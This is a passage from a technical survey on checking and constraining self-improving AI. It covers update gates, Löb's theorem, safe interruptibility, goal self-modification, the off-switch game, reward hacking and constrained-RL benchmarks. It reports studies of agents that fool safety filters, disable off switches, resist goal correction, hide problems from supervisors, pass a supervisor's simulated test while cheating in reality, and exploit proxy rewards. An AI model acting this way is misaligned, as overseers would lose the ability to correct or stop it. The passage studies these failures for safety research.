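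Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected such restrictions. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of program, such as train scheduling, while problems like epidemics and climate change need general programs. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from their theorem. Programmers also write train-scheduling software in general-purpose languages, and some programs in a language can be checkable even if others aren't.

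Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to Melo and colleagues on different grounds. Even if somebody can check each finite machine, no algorithm can establish a property for all finite machines at once, and a system that rewrites itself might become any of them. The paper also applies Rice's theorem to updates, showing that for a broad class of update rules, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the update would leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

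The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion. For example, an update rule that replaces every system with the same unsafe one meets the theorem's conditions, yet it is predictable that a safe system won't stay safe under it. More importantly, engineers can choose which updates are possible. SafeAdapt's policies kept learning new maps inside a certified region, and one proof covered every version.

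### A machine that proves its own rewrites

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would better serve its goal. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, describes the machine as starting with axioms about its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a goal such as expected future reward. Part of the code searches for a proof by generating pairs of proofs and programs for rewriting the machine. The rewrite can change anything, including this proof searcher.

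The abstract of *Gödel Machines* states that each such rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to look for alternatives. This guarantee covers only the goal in the axioms, so it doesn't protect limits left out of that goal. If the goal counts only electricity use, a rewrite that provably reduces it qualifies even if the room overheats. A rewrite that removes an update gate can also qualify if the gate prevents a higher score.

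The guarantee also does not ensure that the machine will ever change. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never find the proof it needs to make a useful rewrite. It also needs axioms that describe its environment accurately, which engineers seldom have.

A subtler obstacle appears when the new version reasons in the same way as the old one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves, in a pattern that repeats like tiles. Suppose a controller acts only when it can prove from axioms $T$ that the action is safe, and it is considering a faster replacement that follows the same rule. It can't check the replacement's future actions one by one, since the point of a faster version is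 to find actions that the old one can't. It does know that whenever the replacement acts, $T$ proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs, for each statement $S$ of the form "this action is safe", the principle

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } S, \text{ then } S.$$

Löb's theorem states that $T$ can prove this principle only for statements $S$ that it can already prove. The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves the principle for some $S$, and add to $T$ the assumption that $S$ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that $T$ does not prove $S$. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "not $S$" to $T$ causes a contradiction exactly when $T$ proves $S$. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $S$.

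The old controller would therefore have to prove every future action safe in advance, which would leave little need for the replacement. The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle remains even when computing power is limited, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for systems that can search only for proofs of limited length.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms, which its predecessor can prove trustworthy. This works for a fixed number of generations, until the weaker systems run out. Another way is to reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit that observation to Stuart Armstrong and use it to sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility.

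The simplest of these results assumes that utility depends only on an agent's outward behavior. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that produces the same behavior without it. Both have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, which Demski and colleagues consider unrealistic for powerful agents. If the agent chooses one action at a time, its choices can fall short of the best policy. Suppose it presses a green or red button twice and receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. A second result assumes that such traps don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

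Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent has no reason to change itself, so an agent with a badly chosen goal would keep it just as reliably.

The obstacle matters little for most engineers, because people who accept $T$ as sound can approve the system's successor themselves. The obstacle becomes serious if people hand the whole approval process to the system and expect it to rely on proof alone.

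### When a learner outgrows its data

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* whether a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from a finite amount of data. Their example is a learner that uses polynomials to sort inputs between −1 and 1 into two classes. In the server room, the input could be the rescaled outdoor temperature, and the classes could be afternoons when the room would overheat and afternoons when it wouldn't. The learner picks a polynomial of degree at most $d$ and predicts overheating when the polynomial's value is positive.

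With $d = 1$, the learner can draw a single cut-off. It can fit any record of two afternoons at different temperatures, but not three on which only the middle temperature led to overheating. In general, polynomials of degree $d$ can fit any record of $d+1$ afternoons. The VC dimension of a family of predictors, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

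Suppose the learner may also raise the degree whenever this improves its score. After 20 afternoons, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit the whole record, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Each increase improved the score, but the perfect fit is no evidence of how well the polynomial will predict the next afternoon.

The theorem concerns every predictor that the system could reach through updates its own rule would accept. Call this combined family $G$. Some finite number of examples is enough to learn to any chosen accuracy and confidence, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if

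$$\mathrm{VC}(G) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K.$$

If the capacity is finite, a standard bound ensures that with $m$ independent examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, measured error and true error differ by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for every predictor in the family at once. A large enough $m$ makes this as small as anybody likes.

If the capacity is infinite, no sample size is enough. For any $m$, there are $2m$ situations that the family can label in every possible way. If coin tosses decide the labels and the learner sees $m$ examples, at least half of the situations are new to it. It can only guess their labels, so its expected error is at least 25%.

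Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Each polynomial family in the example has finite capacity, but the combined family of all degrees doesn't.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a gate that accepts a new version only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a family fixed in advance, with capacity at most $K$, and it must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most by which measured and true error can differ for any member of the family. The old version's measured error may be too high by up to $\varepsilon$ and the new one's too low by up to $\varepsilon$, so a measured gain of this size guarantees a true gain of at least $\tau$. Because the bound covers the whole family at once, the gate can reuse the same validation data for every update.

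This security requires each update to make a large improvement. Suppose the constant in the bound were 1, the capacity 20, the confidence 95%, and the validation set 10,000 examples. Then $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.048, and an update would have to cut the measured error by nearly 10 percentage points plus $\tau$. The gate can also accept only a limited number of updates. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20. As with other gates, either the system must be unable to weaken this one, or another gate must check changes to it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that adding gates to check other gates leads to a regress, which they don't claim to solve.

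The theorem is about whether a system generalises from data, not whether it obeys a limit. A controller with very low capacity can predict the temperature perfectly and still overheat the room to save electricity, while one with unlimited capacity can stay below 27 °C because a shield blocks its bad commands. The theorem also doesn't predict that large learners will fail, and large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case bounds imply. A network of fixed size has finite capacity however often its weights change, so only a system that can keep growing, for instance by adding layers, memory or code, can reach unlimited capacity.

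A later position paper by the same researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that people's corrections are also data, so a system whose capacity far exceeds the number of corrections may fit each one as a special case. For example, if people correct a heating controller after it overheats a room on three Mondays, it might learn to be careful only on Mondays. This failure is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it or claim to have validated the idea on deployed systems.

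### A gate that sorts updates by their features

Running thousands of tests on every update is slow, so engineers may prefer a gate that classifies each update as safe or unsafe from a few quickly measured features, such as the size of the change or the scores on some short tests. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proved a limit on such gates.

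For the $n$th proposal, let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe. Let $\mathrm{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate, be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The condition on $\delta_n$ keeps the total risk finite, and the condition on $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ prevents the gate from achieving this by eventually rejecting everything.

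The proof assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that any set of feature values that safe updates can produce with positive probability is also possible for unsafe ones. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of features for safe and unsafe updates, and let $A$ be the set of feature values that the gate accepts. Let $\ell = dP^+/dP^-$ be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a value is among safe updates than among unsafe ones. Then for any $\alpha > 1$, Hölder's inequality gives

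$$\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A \ell \, dP^- \;\le\; \Big(\int \ell^{\alpha}\, dP^-\Big)^{1/\alpha} \Big(\int_A dP^-\Big)^{1-1/\alpha} = C\,\delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The last integral over $A$ is $\delta$, the chance of accepting an unsafe update. The constant $C$ depends on how much the two distributions differ, and a better gate can't change it. The theorem assumes that $C$ is finite for a large enough $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, the bound is $C\sqrt{\delta}$, so making the gate 100 times less likely to accept unsafe updates lowers the bound on its chance of accepting safe ones by a factor of 10.

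Now suppose the risk falls as a power of $n$, so that $\delta_n \le c/n^p$ with $p > 1$. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le \frac{C c^{\beta}}{n^{p\beta}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is large enough, $p\beta$ is greater than 1 and the sum of these terms is finite. For example, with $p = 2$ and $\alpha = 4$, the terms shrink like $1/n^{1.5}$. The gate therefore accepts only a finite number of safe updates on average, even if the system runs forever.

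Some slower schedules, such as $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$, also keep the total risk finite, and Scrivens notes that the theorem doesn't rule out meeting both conditions with them. For a run of $N$ proposals with a total risk budget $B$, there is a ceiling that applies to every schedule. Suppose the features follow normal distributions with equal spread, whose means are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier spreads its risk evenly, and its acceptances of safe updates add up to

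$$U^* = N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a million proposals with $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the risk per proposal is one in a million and $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6})$ is about −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, for which $\Phi$ is about 0.000087, so the ceiling is about 87. Scrivens contrasts this with about 500,000 for a gate that proves safety, a figure that assumes the gate accepts half of all safe proposals. Both totals also suppose that every proposal is safe, since they add up acceptance rates for safe updates only.

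The contrast depends heavily on the separation. The same formula gives about 40,000 for a separation of 3 and nearly 600,000 for a separation of 5, which is more than the proof-based gate accepts. But Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical systems, and even the largest of these gives a ceiling below 2.

Engineers can increase the separation between safe and unsafe updates by running more tests. If one test separates them by 0.1 standard deviations, the average of 2,500 independent tests of the same kind separates them by 5. The statistical gates described earlier can avoid the theorem by collecting more evidence for each successive proposal instead of relying on features that never become more informative.

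### A way out through proof

Scrivens also describes a gate that never accepts an unsafe update, provided its assumptions hold. Start with weights $\theta_0$ that keep the system safe in every scenario on a list, with a margin $m$ to spare. Suppose somebody has also proved that moving the weights by a distance $x$ changes the relevant outcome by at most $Lx$. Every set of weights closer to $\theta_0$ than

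$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

is then safe in those scenarios. If the hottest inlet temperature on the list is 25 °C, the margin is 2 °C. If $L$ is 4 °C per unit of distance, the gate can accept any weights within half a unit of the original ones. The result is a spherical version of a certified region.

Such a gate still sorts updates into two classes by their distance from $\theta_0$. The theorem does not apply to it because no unsafe update lies within the proven distance, which violates the assumption of overlap. The theorem would also not apply to any other classifier that used a feature with values that only safe updates produce. Here, the proof shows that distance has such values.

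Improvement is also limited, even if the system accepts updates forever. All the accepted weights lie in one ball around $\theta_0$, so performance cannot exceed the best achievable within that ball. Exceeding that limit requires a new ball, just as a larger change requires a new certified region.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, training only 147,456 added weights. An update counted as safe if it kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 sampled updates inside the ball were safe, and the gate accepted an estimated 35.2% of safe updates.

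The zero error rate is conditional on $L$, which Scrivens estimated by moving the weights in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five for safety. The estimate was 0.168, which gives a radius of about 97 in the formula. The experiment capped the radius at 2.53, and the smallest remaining margin inside that ball was 16.26 out of 16.31, so the sampled updates barely changed the quantity that defined safety. Outside the ball, eight of 100 updates broke the limit, all of them at more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. Unless all eight were more than 38 times the capped radius away, the estimate of $L$ was too low to justify the formula's radius. Even without that problem, 50 samples with no violations would support only a failure rate below about 6%.

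Scrivens reports that calculated bounds remove the need to estimate $L$ for models with up to 17,408 adjustable weights. For larger models, similar calculations give a proven ball with room for only about 3.5 training steps in GPT-2 and 2.3 in a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B. The proof method therefore works best when an update changes few weights or changes them very little. It is also much easier to write down a limit on perplexity than a limit on harmful behaviour.

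### Which limits affect real systems

Scrivens's theorem is the most likely to affect systems that engineers build now, because it doesn't assume unlimited memory, universal programs or a system that reasons about itself. A gate that relies on the same easily computed features for thousands of updates has to accept growing risk or reject nearly everything, unless those features separate safe updates from unsafe ones very well.

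Rice's theorem matters when an agent writes ordinary code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in Python, and people expect a gate to judge whatever it writes. Such a gate must reject some safe programs, run programs under a time limit, or accept a risk of error. The theorem doesn't prevent a fixed shield from controlling the actions of a program that no checker could analyse. Löb's theorem affects only systems that must justify their successors by their own proofs, which no current system does. The capacity boundary affects systems that can keep growing, and only if people want a learning guarantee for every possible distribution of data.

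The wording of a limit also affects whether anyone can confirm compliance. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record can settle the question. A finite record can confirm that "the controller obtains approval before its first chiller command", because nothing the controller does later can undo that. It can't confirm that "the controller never changes a chiller without approval", since the next command might break the rule. To enforce a rule like the second, engineers have to restrict which programs may run or check each command as the controller issues it.

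## Whether a learner has reason to work around its limits: the theory

Checking every command works against any learner that can't influence the check. If the learner can influence it, the outcome depends on what training rewards. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Training can cause this whenever an action that gets past the filter earns more reward than the action the filter would substitute.

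### How an override can change what a system learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside. Its designers value the outdoor work more, but when it rains, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from the reward it loses this way, it will stay indoors even in good weather.

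Whether this happens depends on a small detail of the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, Q-learning updates the table by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

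and Sarsa by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the action the robot carries out, even if a person forced it.

An example in the warehouse, using numbers from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, shows the difference. Let $\gamma = 0.5$. Sorting earns 0.9 per step, so sorting forever is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. Going outside earns 1, and so does each further step there, so going out and staying out is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ if there are no interruptions.

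Suppose a person carries the robot back in on half of its outdoor steps, which earns 0. When this happens after the robot goes outside, the bracket in Q-learning's update is still $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, because the best outdoor action is still worth 2. Sarsa uses the value of being carried in, which is $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so its bracket is 1.5. Averaging this with the undisturbed trips moves Sarsa's estimate for going outside toward 1.75, which is already less than 1.8. The estimate settles at about 1.63 once later updates use the lowered estimates, so the Sarsa robot stays indoors. If it could disable its off switch, it would have reason to do so by the same arithmetic.

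The repair makes Sarsa use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa both converge to the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. They prove a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every computable deterministic environment, though no real computer could run it. High intelligence alone therefore doesn't imply that an agent will resist interruption.

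The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. An emergency stop that always works could prevent this, so the proofs allow the learner to ignore some presses of the button. In one permitted schedule, the share it ignores falls as $1/\log t$, to 14% after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A controller acting every five minutes would take nine and a half years to reach a million steps. Nobody would install a stop button that fails this often, but if engineers make it work every time, they lose the guarantee that the system learns the best behaviour. Q-learning would still leave the override out of its update target. In a neural network, though, the low rewards that follow overrides could affect the estimates for other actions, because the estimates share weights.

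### Which algorithms adapt to being overridden

Whether a learner has reason to work around its limits depends on whether the quantity it optimises is calculated as if the system will carry out its chosen actions. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, don't calculate it this way. Researchers first thought the difference was whether an algorithm learns off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another, as Q-learning does and Sarsa doesn't. Langlois and Everitt showed that this was wrong, because the repaired Sarsa ignores overrides even though it also learns on-policy.

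In one test by Langlois and Everitt, an agent chose between doing a job in reality and doing it in a simulation. In either place it could work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. A supervisor first ran the policy in simulation and, if it cheated there, stopped it from cheating in reality. Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid games. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random.

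| Algorithm | Supervised job | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, repaired Sarsa | Cheats everywhere, and the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Works honestly in simulation, cheats in reality | Yes | No |

On the supervised job, each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward, and its policy is the most worrying because it passes the supervisor's test. Q-learning's failure is easy to see and correct. But an algorithm that ignores overrides drinks the whisky, because it also ignores damage to itself.

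Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy gradients, which make an action more likely if high reward follows it. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), these methods are not safely interruptible by default, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives that when a supervisor replaces an action, that step contributes nothing to the gradient, so the policy can stay unreliable in the states where the supervisor intervenes most. The policy's earlier actions still receive credit or blame for the reward that follows the override. If overrides reduce reward, training therefore discourages the earlier actions that led to them, and hiding a problem from the supervisor can prevent an override as effectively as avoiding the problem.

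Even a policy with no reason to avoid an override can handle one badly. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of past observations. During an override, that memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy didn't choose, and the risk of a collision rises after the policy regains control. Giving the policy information about the interruption cut these later collisions by 74% in the best design.

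### Whether an agent would change its own goal

The results on interruption assume that the reward stays fixed, but an agent that can edit its own code might change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can type a certain command to replace its goal with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

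Suppose honest play earns the program 0.6 per move on average. After the change it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by the old standard. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future by the goal it will have then. It gives the change a 1 and makes it.
- An "ignorant" agent overlooks the effect of the change on its later play. It expects 0.6 either way, so it may damage itself by accident.
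- A "realistic" agent predicts its later play correctly and scores it by its present goal. It gives the change 0.1 and leaves its goal alone.

In symbols, the realistic agent values an action $a$ after a history $h$ as

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\big],$$

where $u_t$ is the score under its present goal, $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will have after any change, and $V_t$ also uses the present goal. The theorem is that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will choose actions that are just as good by the original goal. The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins. Nor does it count ordinary weight updates as self-modification, because the rule that makes them stays the same.

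A realistic agent therefore also judges other people's corrections by its present goal. If engineers find they left humidity out of the server room's goal, adding it will raise the electricity bill. That increase is a loss under the uncorrected goal, so the agent scores higher if it prevents the correction. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may also turn off its own exploration or learning, since both can lower the reward it expects. A design that protects the goal can therefore make the system less adaptive as well as harder to correct.

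Perfect optimisation is a strong assumption, and the result doesn't survive without it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss of future value is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

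With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the most an agent can lose is 100. The formula gives a loss of 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500 and the full 100 after about 920. Because of discounting, a disaster 920 steps away lowers the agent's discounted value today by less than 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept a rewrite that leads to it. Errors in knowledge don't compound like this. If the agent optimises perfectly but its goal is slightly wrong, the corresponding bound stays at 2 however long it runs.

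These are worst cases, in which an agent can make any change at any time and nobody corrects it. Real agents have fewer options, but every system trained for a finite time is an imperfect optimiser. An agent that never resists correction may still stop learning from it, which is the risk Wang and colleagues raised about systems that outgrow their data.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the broader claim that any rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to pursue a goal it has, because the old goal is no longer its own after the change. This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions from rationality alone, but it doesn't affect the theorem, in which the agent keeps its goal because its designers built it to compare futures by that goal.

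### When an agent gains by letting people switch it off

An agent that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount $U$ to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

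Suppose the server-room controller has a new cooling schedule and is 70% sure that it is worth €100 to the operators. Otherwise it will cost them €100. Acting at once is worth €40 on average. If the operators always judge correctly, waiting is worth €70, because they approve the good schedule and stop the bad one. The controller gains €30 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, the gain from waiting is

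$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. With a perfectly rational person, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also do harm.

The gain from waiting shrinks if the operators make mistakes. If they judge correctly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $100q - 30$ euros, which exceeds €40 only if $q$ is above 0.7. With equal stakes like these, waiting is better only if the operators' accuracy exceeds the controller's confidence. A controller that is 99% sure would therefore ignore operators who are right 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler.

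The operators gain from letting the controller act alone if its confidence is justified, but that confidence may be misplaced. Suppose training has made the controller 99% sure of schedules that are good only 70% of the time. It will act alone and earn an average of €40, when waiting for operators who are right 90% of the time would have earned €60. Continued learning tends to raise confidence, and nothing in the game ensures that accuracy rises with it. Designers can't simply make the agent very uncertain, because it then becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

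Later work has made these conditions more precise. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge: an agent that can learn what people want in some other way may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. For example, an agent that reads its operators' emails might not need to wait for their decision.

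The most damaging objection for present systems, raised in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), is that the game assumes an agent that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to ensure. A controller trained only to cut electricity bills has no such aim, so the game gives it no reason to wait for the operators. The paper instead describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and has no reason to prevent or cause the press. An extension covers new agents that the agent builds. Engineers would still have to train a system that pursues the modified goal, and training on a reward doesn't guarantee that. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks for less, since the agent must shut down on request, and must not try to prevent such requests, only in specified circumstances. The agent may also encourage a shutdown when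 its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

### When a proxy reward is safe to maximise

Designers could avoid much of this trouble if they had a reward that was safe to push as high as possible. Usually they have a proxy, such as the electricity bill, for a true reward that also includes the health of the servers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

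$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. It may give equal scores to two plans that the owner ranks differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

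That safety disappears once the robot may choose at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten (1 per day against 0.9), but the owner gets less from it (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If policies may randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards weight those frequencies differently enough to rank some policies differently, some small shift in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. The result still holds for policies that are nearly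 optimal or nearly deterministic, because small shifts remain possible.

With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. But the theorem doesn't imply that an engineer's proxy is unhackable, and checking would require knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the harmful pair of policies. A hackable proxy can therefore work well in a short training run, though more training may still lead to those policies.

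*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. It assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under an existing base policy, and counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected proxy is not hackable in this sense. An engineer could plausibly meet this standard, but it doesn't enforce a limit. If the true reward combines savings with a penalty for overheating, a new policy can overheat the room more often than the old one and still earn a higher total reward.

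Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies, limiting how hard training optimises the proxy, or not relying on reward at all. A shield restricts what policies can do, but the proxy usually remains hackable among the behaviours the shield allows. If it lowered the bill, a shielded controller could keep the air below 27 °C and still wear out the chillers by switching them on and off all day.

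## Tests of constrained learning in simulators and on robots

Researchers can measure how well a limit holds by letting a learner practise in a simulator and counting the breaches. Many of these tests use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, or a successor to it. In a typical task, a robot earns reward for reaching successive goals, and the simulator counts a breach whenever the robot enters a hazard. The shortest route often crosses a hazard, so the reward pushes the robot towards the limit, much as rewarding a low electricity bill pushes the server room towards 27 °C.

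### Staying within an average budget

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared eight algorithms on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each policy for 500 million steps and repeated the training ten times. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per test episode was below 25.

The table covers four of the algorithms. PPO is a standard policy-gradient method and ignores the limit. The second algorithm subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from PPO's reward, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts that multiple during training. FOCOPS is a trust-region method, meaning it restricts how far each update can move the policy.

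| Algorithm | Easy tasks within the limit | Medium | Hard | Tasks with the best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 24 |

The fixed penalty did well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, probably because the right penalty size depends on the task. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within 23 of the 24 limits but rarely earned the most reward.

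The loss in performance from constraints can be small. In one navigation episode, PPO reached 33 goals by driving through hazards, while a constrained policy reached 31 and avoided most of the hazards. Some of the apparent loss also comes from poor tuning. On a block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods from 25–34 to about 81, above the reward of FOCOPS.

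These results don't carry over reliably to other tests. Sauté, a method that shows the policy how much of its budget remains, stayed within only 6 of the 24 limits in CRAX. But *ProSh* (2025) compared a new shielded learner with five other methods on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and in most cases Sauté was the only one of those five that was safe during training. Chance may explain part of the difference, since ProSh used three training runs per method. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a final score typically extends 40% on either side of the average.

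### When a single breach counts

A system can breach its limits in every episode and still meet an average budget of 25. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) applied a stricter standard, the probability that the system never leaves its safe region.

Goodall's shield uses a simple backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before the learned policy acts, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the policy's proposed action and then switched to the backup. It allows the action only if the whole predicted path stays safe, with a margin for uncertainty, and ends inside the set. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty is large where it has little data and shrinks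 as it gets more.

The table gives the average reward at the end of training, with the probability of staying safe in brackets. CPO is another trust-region method.

| Task | Goodall's shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Steer around an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
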